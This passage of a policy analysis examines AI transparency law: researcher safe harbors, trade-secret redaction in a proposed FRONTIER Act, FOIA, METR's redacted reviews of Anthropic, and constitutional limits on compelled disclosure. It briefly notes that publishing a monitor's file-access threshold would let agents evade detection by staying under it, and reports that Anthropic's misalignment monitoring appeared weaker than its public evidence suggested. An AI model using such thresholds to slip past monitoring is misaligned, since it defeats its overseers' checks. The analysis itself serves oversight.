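3. **A test of conduct.** Protection should depend on whether the researcher took reasonable care. A draft Latvian law would depend partly on whether the system suffered harm, so a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile server crashed.
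4. **Protection from every likely claim.** The clause should bar claims for breach of terms, and under the CFAA, section 1201 and similar state laws. It should also let researchers share testing tools with each other, which a section 1201 exemption can't authorize.
5. **Protection of accounts.** A company that suspended a registered researcher would have to give a reason, and an independent reviewer would decide within, say, ten business days.
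6. **Reporting rules.** These should include a standard form, a coordinator and a default deadline, with no right for the company to veto publication.
7. **Clear exclusions.** Researchers should remain liable for careless damage, for copying more personal data than they need, and for using a test to build a competing product.
8. **Cover for the whole product.** The clause should bind both the developer and any business that builds on its model.

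Congress should also make contract terms that conflict with the safe harbor unenforceable and entitle researchers who defeat a lawsuit to recover their legal fees. Without fee recovery, a company could still silence a small group by making it pay for a year of litigation before a judge applied the safe harbor.

Two smaller changes would help people who use AI to test other systems. A federal law could follow Connecticut in defining a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization, which excludes authorized tests. The disclose.io review also recommends adding a sentence that says nothing in the law requires developers to refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. Developers have no such duty now, but their lawyers could cite the sentence if an auditor asked why a model had helped someone look for a security hole.

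## Trade secrets, security and redaction

The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact any document it requires them to publish, to protect trade secrets, security and a few other interests. A researcher may need some of the redacted material to check a safety claim. The text the U.S. House of Representatives received in July doesn't define "trade secret", so companies and officials would have to borrow a definition from existing law.

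### What counts as a trade secret

Under the main federal definition, in 18 U.S.C. 1839, almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue someone who steals a secret or knowingly uses a stolen one.

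Trade secret law allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so someone who works out part of a model's architecture from its answers hasn't stolen a trade secret, though they may have broken the company's terms. Trade secret law also gives companies no general right to withhold information from a regulator. Publication threatens a company more than disclosure to a regulator does because it permanently ends the secrecy, and companies may claim that a law requiring publication takes their property without compensation.

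Training methods fit the definition of a trade secret well. Suppose a competitor is considering 20 training techniques, only one of which works, and each costs $5 million to try. Trying them in random order would take 10.5 attempts on average and cost about $52 million. Learning which one works would save the competitor more than $47 million. Even a list of ten failures would save it $25 million, so failed experiments can be trade secrets too.

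A model's training data mixture, architectural details and weights are plausibly trade secrets because a competitor could use them to build a better model for less money. The total computing power used in training is less clearly a secret, because outsiders can often estimate it.

A safety test score is rarely a trade secret. Companies advertise their best scores at launch, and a competitor can't build anything from knowing that another company's model got 62 percent on a chemistry test. Scores for an unreleased model may qualify for a few months, because they show how far ahead the company is. The fact that an incident happened is even less likely to qualify. A company may lose customers when people learn that someone stole its model's weights, but courts generally look for a competitive advantage in the information itself, and avoiding embarrassment doesn't count as one.

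Researchers can learn a lot about a system from its results, even when its formula is secret. US courts have used software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and its developer treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, working without the formula, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. The developer disputed the analysis, and academics then proved, also without the formula, that several reasonable measures of fairness can't all hold at once when groups reoffend at different rates.

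Congress has separated results from methods before. The Toxic Substances Control Act doesn't let companies keep health and safety studies of chemicals confidential, but it protects the parts that would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. In 1983 a federal appeals court similarly held that safety and effectiveness data for lens implants were not trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), because the data had only a loose connection to how companies made the lenses, though they might still be confidential for other reasons. An AI law could provide that safety test results and the fact that an incident occurred are not trade secrets, but that training methods can be.

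### Secrets that protect against attackers

Anthropic says it doesn't publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A law should treat these reasons differently. Leaking a commercial secret mostly hurts the company, and the secret loses value as competitors catch up, but a leaked recipe for a nerve agent could hurt anyone and stays dangerous.

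Security can justify removing a detail from a report while keeping the finding. Suppose a company's monitor flags any AI agent that opens more than 50 files in a minute. Publishing that threshold would help attackers avoid detection by staying within the limit. But the company could safely report that the monitor caught 83 of 100 planted attacks, which is the figure researchers would want most.

Rival states complicate the distinction because they can be both competitors and attackers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have NIST help companies resist foreign campaigns to copy American models by training on their answers. One sponsor stressed how expensive it is for US companies to stay ahead. That concern is real, but this kind of copying uses the product's answers, so removing paragraphs from a safety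 report would do little to prevent it. Secrecy does more to protect training methods and the defenses around model weights.

| Information | Useful to a competitor | Useful to an attacker | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods and data mixture | Yes | Rarely | Withhold for a limited time |
| Exact prompts that defeat a safeguard | A little | Yes | Withhold until the company fixes the weakness |
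| A model's useful answers about weapons | No | Yes | Withhold indefinitely |
| Share of planted attacks that a monitor caught | A little | A little | Publish |
| Safety test score of a released model | A little | A little | Publish |
| Date and type of an incident | Rarely | Rarely | Publish, after a short delay if the weakness remains |

### The two redaction rules in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill has one redaction rule for the documents that section 4 requires and a stricter one for IVO assessments under section 5.

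| | Section 4(f) | Section 5(m) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Frameworks, transparency reports and compliance audits | IVO assessment reports |
| Test | The redaction protects a listed interest | The redaction goes no further than "reasonably necessary" to protect one |
| Listed interests | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | The first five, plus personal privacy |
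| What the public learns about the gap | Its character and a justification | The same, including for material in a confidential annex |
| Full text for officials | Developer sends it to the Under Secretary | IVO sends it to the Under Secretary; the Attorney General can ask for it |
| Review of a redaction | No procedure | Under Secretary decides within 30 days of an official's request |

Section 4(f) doesn't limit how much a company may remove. If one sentence in a ten-page chapter contained a trade secret, the company could correctly argue that removing the whole chapter protected the secret. The Attorney General could still sue a company whose redactions protected nothing on the list, but recovering the text through a lawsuit would be slow. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires redactions to be "necessary". Congress could copy the "reasonably necessary" test from section 5 into section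 4 without creating a new mechanism.

The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" is a problem in both rules because a broad reading would let a company remove most of its safety report, which is largely about how it prevents risks. The sponsors presumably meant details such as the monitor's 50-file limit. A narrower phrase, such as "details that would materially help someone defeat a safeguard", would cover those.

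Section 4 is also inconsistent about compliance audits. Under section 4(f), a developer that redacts a publication must send the Under Secretary the full text. But section 4(c) requires the developer to send officials the redacted audit report and gives them access, on request, to a report "redacted consistent with subsection (f)". A developer could argue that the audit rule takes precedence because it is more specific, in which case officials would see no more of the audit than the public does. Adding one sentence that gives officials the full audit report would fix the inconsistency.

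The review procedure in section 5(j)(2) is the better model, though it has gaps. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general may ask for a review if they decide that a redaction is too broad, and the Under Secretary may read the full report privately before ruling. State attorneys general might have to judge a redaction without knowing what it covers, because section 5(j) would send them the redacted copy, although section 5(k) seems to entitle them to the original. The bill also doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary order a corrected version, although a developer that left an improper redaction in place would risk daily penalties.

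Researchers cannot start a review, which is a strange omission because they are the people most likely to notice that a missing number matters. An AI company's redactions would have more protection from outside challenge than many national security secrets. Members of the public have long been able to ask an agency to review whether a particular classified document should stay secret, and to appeal to a panel from several agencies if it refuses.

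Letting outsiders challenge redactions would add little work for officials. Suppose five very large developers each published two IVO reports a year, with 40 redactions per report. If outsiders challenged all 400 and each review took half a day, the work would occupy about one full-time employee. The Under Secretary might be able to create a process for these challenges without Congress, because section 3(e) allows regulations on "procedures applicable to redactions". But a company could object that the bill names only three kinds of official who may request a review, so it would be safer to put outsiders' right to request one in the statute.

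Developers would have to publish only the regular assessment reports, so some IVO findings would never reach the redaction stage. If an IVO withdrew a favorable finding, it would send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer, but the developer wouldn't have to publish it. The favorable report could stay on the developer's website for months, until the next regular report replaced it. Congress should require developers to publish supplemental reports too, under the same redaction rule.

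### Freedom-of-information requests

Researchers can sometimes get what a company withheld by asking the government for its copy under FOIA. Agencies must release the parts of a record that aren't exempt, and the requester can sue if an agency refuses. Section 5(r) of the July bill would prevent researchers from using FOIA to get "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" that the Under Secretary receives under section 5.

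The exemption applies to a type of document, regardless of its contents. If an IVO report contained one trade secret and 80 harmless pages, officials could withhold all of it. A blanket rule may make companies more candid, and it saves officials from arguing over each line. But section 5(m) already describes what deserves protection, so Congress could exempt only the material that section allows a company to redact. A researcher could then ask a judge to decide whether a redaction was too broad.

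Section 5(r) may also have a drafting flaw. Since 2009, FOIA has let a new statute exempt records only if it specifically cites paragraph (b)(3) of section 552, which covers exemptions in other statutes. Section 5(r) cites section 552 as a whole. A court might find Congress's intention clear enough, but the sponsors could avoid the argument by adding the paragraph number.

Section 4 has no FOIA exemption of its own, so ordinary FOIA law would probably govern the incident reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the full copies of redacted publications. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Because the bill's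 incident channel is expressly confidential, much of what companies sent through it would probably qualify.

But the information must also be commercial. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, held in 2023 that information isn't commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A researcher could argue that the date a company lost control of a model isn't commercial information, even if the company would lose business when it was published. To withhold the date, the agency would also have to show a foreseeable harm from release, unless another law prohibited release.

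It is a bit backward that a researcher could go to court to obtain a company's own account of an incident, but not the independent assessment of whether that company's safeguards were adequate.

### Following one test result

Suppose a developer subject to these rules tests a new model on questions about making chemical weapons, and the model scores 62 percent with its safeguards off. In its framework, the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent. The developer also tests a version that skipped one stage of training, practice on simulated laboratory notebooks, and that version scores 31 percent.

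Safety researchers would want the comparison because it suggests that more training of the same kind could make the next model more dangerous, but competitors would also want it, since it reveals a method that works.

In the transparency report, the developer must give the results of its risk assessments. It could remove only the name of the method and write that leaving out one training stage cut the score from 62 to 31 percent. Or it could remove the whole table, including the 62 percent score. Section 4(f) would require a justification either way, and "to protect a trade secret" would fit both. Without the table, readers couldn't tell that the model had crossed the company's own threshold. The bill's ban on false impressions would help only if the remaining text implied that the model hadn't crossed it.

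The compliance auditor would see the full table, compare 62 with 50, check that the stronger safeguards were in place before release, and report the result. The report wouldn't need to mention notebooks, so the developer could publish this part of the audit without exposing the method. But section 4(f) would again let the developer remove the score.

An IVO would have more reason to discuss the method, especially if the developer planned to use ten times as many notebooks in its next model. It could put the details in a confidential annex and write in the main report that one training stage accounted for half the score and that the developer planned to expand it. Section 5(m) would let the developer withhold the annex, but it would struggle to show that withholding the 62 percent figure was reasonably necessary.

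The Under Secretary would hold full copies of the transparency report and the IVO report. If a researcher requested them under FOIA, officials would almost certainly withhold the name of the method. They might have to release the score from the transparency report, but section 5(r) would let them withhold the entire IVO report.

A competitor would learn even from the careful redaction that some training stage can double a model's score on chemistry questions, and might start looking for it. The developer could reasonably ask to publish the comparison a few months late, but it would have no good reason to delay the 62 percent figure.

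### What secrecy has cost so far

METR's embedded work at Anthropic is the best available test of how much readers lose to redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, such as the doubled pace of improvement, but the report omits much of the evidence for them.

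*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its evidence, which included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. Much of this evidence is close to the core of what trade secret law protects. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

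The loss is larger than it would be for a simple measurement, which the public could accept on METR's word. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Other experts might notice something they missed, but can't see the evidence. The uncertainty matters in practice, because a year's progress at the old rate would take about nine months at METR's low figure of 1.3 times and four months at its high figure of 3.

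METR limited the damage from redaction by negotiating a right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, which is a reasonable guess, but readers cannot test it. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and he suggests that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

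On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic requesting the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee.

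Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's worry about accelerating other developers is more than commercial, because faster progress everywhere could leave less time for safety work. But the information would help a competitor only if the parliamentary committee leaked it, so the dispute should be about whether the committee can keep the information confidential and which of its staff would read the report. The FRONTIER Act would avoid such a dispute over IVO reports in the United States, since the Under Secretary would receive them in full.

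Secrecy has also hidden information that was hardly a trade secret. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

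Disclosing that Anthropic was unsure whether its figure was above or below two seems unlikely to help a competitor train a better model. But the public needed to know, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic could also have redacted nonpublic information from that review, and to its credit, it let METR publish the disagreement.

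In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) found a similar gap between the public and private evidence about misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

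Companies can also leave evidence out without marking a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence that it only summarized, including internal research tests and a staff survey. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not examine whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

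Section 4(f) has the same gap. It requires a developer to justify redactions, but not to explain why it left evidence out of the report entirely. The section 5 rule is a little better because it also covers material that is in a confidential annex but not in the public version. A list of the main evidence behind each conclusion, noting whether the public can see it, would close most of the gap. METR's table shows that a company and an evaluator can agree on such a list even when the material is very sensitive.

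### NetChoice's objection to audits and data sharing

The tech industry group NetChoice has objected to sharing this information even with auditors. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the June discussion draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). NetChoice supported the overall effort but wanted those parts changed. Hedger commented before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but the bill kept mandatory audits, so the concern still applies.

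The word "entrepreneurs" is misleading because the audit duties in both the draft and the July bill apply only to large developers, which can afford a secure room and legal counsel.

Showing a secret to an auditor doesn't end its legal protection either. The owner only has to take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a confidentiality agreement is a standard one. The July bill would let developers require such agreements and on-site review. Officials who leak trade secrets without legal authority already face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs under 18 U.S.C. 1905. Anthropic gave METR some of its most sensitive data though no law required it to, which suggests that a large developer can find the risk acceptable.

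NetChoice is right that every extra copy of a secret gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March they stole a key for public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator with secrets from five developers would be a more attractive target than small nonprofits usually are. Licensing rules for IVOs should therefore include security standards, and an IVO shouldn't keep copies of material it can consult on the developer's premises.

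The objection about private records also partly applies to the July text. An IVO investigating misuse might need to read users' conversations. The bill lets a developer set security limits on an IVO to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but it doesn't mention users' privacy. It also leaves privacy out of the reasons for limiting a compliance auditor. Personal information can be redacted from the published IVO report, but by then the IVO may have copied thousands of chats. Adding the protection of personal data to both sets of reasons would answer this part of the objection without weakening the audits.

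### Ways to share without publishing

A confidential annex is the simplest tool, and section 5(m) already provides for one. It keeps the main report readable and lets officials see the rest. Companies may press to put everything awkward in the annex, but an evaluator who has read both versions can guard against that. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 pilot risk report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the redactions. Congress could make this routine by having the IVO state in the public report whether it considers each redaction justified and whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion.

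Reading rooms suit documents that a few people need to read but not copy. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI over copyright agreed that their lawyers would inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. The same arrangement could work for congressional staff who want to read METR's full report. It works badly for statistics, because a researcher can't check 50,000 records by eye.

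For large datasets, researchers need a secure computing environment like the one for the study of distressed users. The Census Bureau has run such centers for decades. Researchers with approved projects analyze confidential records about individual businesses, and staff check the results for anything that would identify a company before releasing them. An AI version could let a university team test whether a monitor failed more often in long sessions without learning how the monitor works.

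A neutral host could also keep researchers from losing work to a developer's mistakes. Lawyers for the *New York Times* spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company supplied. In November 2024, they said OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their work, though they had no reason to think it was deliberate.

Delayed release works best for commercial secrets, and it would also suit ARI's proposed filings on automated research. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, most confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Ten years would be far too long in AI. A redaction protecting a training method could expire after two years, and the company could renew it if competitors still hadn't discovered the method.

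Aggregate figures can reveal confidential data when only a few companies report. Suppose three developers confidentially report that AI agents use 20, 30 and 70 percent of their research computing power, and the government publishes only the average, 40 percent. The first company can use its own figure to calculate that the other two average 50 percent. If the second company then discloses its 30 percent, the first can calculate that the third company's figure is 70 percent. The government could instead publish a range or a direction of change, such as "all three companies increased the share by at least half". Competitors would learn much less, and researchers would still have evidence that automation was growing across the industry.

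## Constitutional limits on compelled disclosure

A developer could also argue that a transparency law is unconstitutional, regardless of how the law treats redactions. It could claim that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, or that publication takes its trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. xAI has made both claims against California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. Most of the law on these questions comes from older cases about products such as drugs, pesticides and cigarettes.

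### Three tests for compelled speech

A disclosure law's chances in court depend heavily on which test the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |
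| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most laws pass the first test, and few pass the last.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services.

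In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law about crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and that abortion was not an uncontroversial topic. Developers can therefore cite *NIFLA* against required disclosures on controversial topics, but the government can respond that the Court said it was not questioning factual disclosures about commercial products.

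The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court said a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but the reports made companies give opinions on politically charged topics in the state's terms. It applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it had applied the same test to a law requiring online businesses to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content.

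In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that required drug manufacturers to report to a state agency their costs, profits and the factors behind large price increases. The majority saw this as economic information about particular products. It upheld the law under *Central Hudson* without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought the state was compelling companies to discuss their pricing strategy, which he did not consider commercial speech.

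These Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind courts elsewhere, and a developer might be able to challenge a federal law in another circuit.

### Four duties under those tests

No court seems to have applied these tests to a frontier safety document, so the following estimates are untested:

| Duty | Most likely test | Risk of losing in court |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a test score | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Low |
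| Publish a risk assessment | *Central Hudson*, possibly strict scrutiny | Moderate |
| Explain a safety policy | *Central Hudson*, possibly strict scrutiny | Moderate |
| Give an auditor confidential access | A lenient test for existing records | Low |

The litigation over California's climate disclosure laws offers a parallel to the distinction between test scores and risk assessments. SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. A district court treated SB 253 as a factual disclosure under *Zauderer* and applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during an appeal, but not SB 253. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the court issued no opinion, so the order may reflect a wish to pause the law more than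 a view of the speech claim. At oral argument in January, the judges discussed the difference between standardized data and narrative that requires judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*.

A company required to disclose its model's score of 62 percent on a chemical weapons test would be reporting a number its own staff had measured, much as it would with emissions data. A requirement to label the model "dangerous" would be much harder to defend, because experts disagree about what a given score implies. The Ninth Circuit has rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

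Risk assessments involve more judgment. A developer would cite *NetChoice*, since it too would have to give an opinion on the harm its product might do. The government could answer that *NetChoice* concerned harm from content, whereas the FRONTIER Act deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That answer is good but incomplete, because one of the listed risks is that a model gives users dangerous information. The bill would also have companies report assessments made under their own frameworks, in their own words. A law that made companies assess whether their chatbots spread misinformation would be much closer to *X Corp.*

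Courts have allowed disclosure requirements that protect people other than the buyer. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld Vermont's requirement that manufacturers label lamps containing mercury and explain how to dispose of them. Developers might also argue that catastrophic risk mostly threatens bystanders and so has little to do with a sale, but the Vermont ruling counts against that argument.

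The argument is stronger for models that a company uses only internally. The Ninth Circuit treats speech as commercial if it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction, and nobody can buy an unreleased model. A public report on internal models, which Charnock and colleagues suggest as one option, would therefore be legally riskier than a report on a released one. The July bill carries less of this risk because its summaries of internal risk would go to the government confidentially.

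A requirement to publish an existing safety framework looks fairly safe constitutionally, since even *X Corp.* suggested that existing policies could be commercial speech. But the FRONTIER Act would also require a justification for each material change, and *X Corp.* distinguished a policy from a company's "opinions about and reasons for" it. *Stolfi* helps the government on this point because the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a manufacturer could list the factors behind a price increase as a matter of historical fact. Oregon had told the court that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be a sufficient answer.

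An answer that brief would not help a safety researcher much. The redline Zhu recommends would be more useful and easier to defend, because it shows what changed without making the company argue that the change was wise.

Confidential access for auditors raises fewer speech problems because a company that opens its existing records doesn't have to express a view. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule requiring investment managers to report their holdings to the SEC, using a test it compared to the lenient one for ordinary regulation. The Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice* that confidential reports are still subject to First Amendment review, but that case involved opinions the company had to write for the state. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit favored lighter review for routine reports to government but left the question open. Auditors are usually private bodies, so a court would also have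 to decide how far the reasoning about government reports applies to them.

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches could matter more for government-ordered audits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for guest records. Congress could give developers the same chance to contest an audit without letting them veto it.

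### When publication takes a trade secret

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on its pesticides in order to sell them. Whether the agency could disclose the data without paying depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted them:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Result | AI equivalent |
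|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing | No taking | A developer gives officials test data under a law that is silent on secrecy |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | EPA would not disclose data marked as trade secrets | Disclosure could be a taking | A developer files a report under a promise of confidentiality |
| After the 1978 amendments | EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data | No taking | A developer files test results that the law says officials will publish |

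The question in each period was whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected its data to stay secret. The general federal law against officials leaking trade secrets did not create that expectation for the earliest data, because it was not a promise to the companies that submitted data.

If Congress created a confidential channel in 2027 and decided in 2030 to publish everything in it, a developer could seek compensation for trade secrets it filed before the change, but would have a much weaker claim for those it filed afterward. The government could avoid the problem by stating at the start that each filing will become public after two years.

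The Court held that Monsanto couldn't get an order blocking a lawful disclosure if it could sue for compensation afterward. If a company won a takings claim over a federal AI law, the government might therefore still be able to publish the information but have to pay compensation. If publication destroyed five training methods worth $50 million each to their owners, compensation could reach $250 million. Publishing five safety scores would probably cost the government very little, even if a court agreed that they were trade secrets.

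*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that advance notice doesn't always make compelled disclosure constitutional. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed officials to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The companies knew this before they filed, but the federal appeals court in Boston still ruled for them. Its lead opinion rejected the idea that permission to sell a lawful product was a benefit the state could grant in exchange for their recipes.

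Congress let the public see Monsanto's pesticide safety data but kept its manufacturing processes secret, whereas the Massachusetts tobacco law let the state publish something close to the companies' recipes. Requiring AI developers to publish safety results would resemble the pesticide law, while requiring them to publish the exact mixture of their training data would resemble the tobacco law.

In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit took a view closer to *Monsanto*. Oregon's drug law lets officials publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it, and the court reasoned that manufacturers who disliked the risk could stop selling in Oregon. It also relied on the drug industry's long history of regulation. But the court rejected only the manufacturers' claim that every such publication would be a taking, so a company could still win a takings claim over a particular secret.

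AI developers have a better argument than drugmakers that they could expect to keep their methods secret, because they built many of them before any AI disclosure law existed. They could also argue that the FRONTIER Act gives them nothing in return, since many of its duties apply because a developer has trained a model, not as a condition of permission to sell it. The MONITOR Act's licensing system would be closer to *Monsanto*, because a developer would receive a license to release its model in return.

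The July bill avoids most of this problem by letting companies redact trade secrets. Giving auditors access is also fairly safe if they must keep the secrets confidential, because the company can go on using them. In 2005 the same Boston court rejected both speech and takings claims against a Maine law that required pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for health plans, to disclose financial information to their clients. The takings risk would grow if Congress made redactions expire or required companies to release small copies of secret models. No court has decided either question for AI.

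### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013's deadline, and asked for a preliminary injunction in January, according to PPC Land. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods. Goodwin (2026) explains that xAI considers the quality and uniqueness of its data central to its competitive advantage, so publication without payment would be a taking. The company also called the law unconstitutionally vague.

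Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long extracts from his order. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people compare models. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for health questions.

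xAI argued that California really wanted to influence what its models say, and quoted a complaint about biased data. Bernal replied that the quotation came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute.

The judge was inclined to see the disclosures as factual, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under that test but had not shown it was likely to. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because a detailed list follows the phrase "high-level summary".

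The order left the takings claim open but unproven. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. To win such a case, a company will probably have to identify particular secrets and show how the summary would expose them.

On appeal, xAI argues that its summaries do not propose a sale, that it has no economic reason to publish them, and that *Stolfi* involved reports to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 requires companies to address the public directly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and groups respond in a brief that food companies also don't want to disclose saturated fat. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels and point out that xAI made the same comparison when arguing about trade secrets. They also cite Ninth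 Circuit rulings that *Zauderer* applies beyond misleading advertising. On that narrow point they have the better argument, at least in the Ninth Circuit, though the Supreme Court could disagree.

California's weaker point may be how little the law achieves. Under *Central Hudson*, the state must show that the summaries directly advance its interest, and Shen and colleagues found that the first ones were very general. That vagueness helps California against the takings claim, but xAI could argue that the summaries tell consumers too little to justify compelling any speech.

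*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal's March order therefore appears to be the latest ruling.

The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, and xAI filed a supporting brief in March (US Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). One question is whether companies in highly regulated industries have no protected expectation of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). In June the Court asked for the federal government's views (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A ruling for the drugmakers could weaken both AB 2013 and federal disclosure bills.

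SB 53 and the RAISE Act are closer models for a federal law than AB 2013 is, but their constitutionality appears untested. Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss both laws in their June review of the litigation and mention no suit against either.

### Drafting choices that would help

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to products and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For research on trustworthiness, that means asking for measurements. A law could require a company to publish its résumé filter's rejection rates for matched applicants aged 30 and 60. Requiring an essay on whether the filter is biased would be constitutionally riskier and less informative to researchers.

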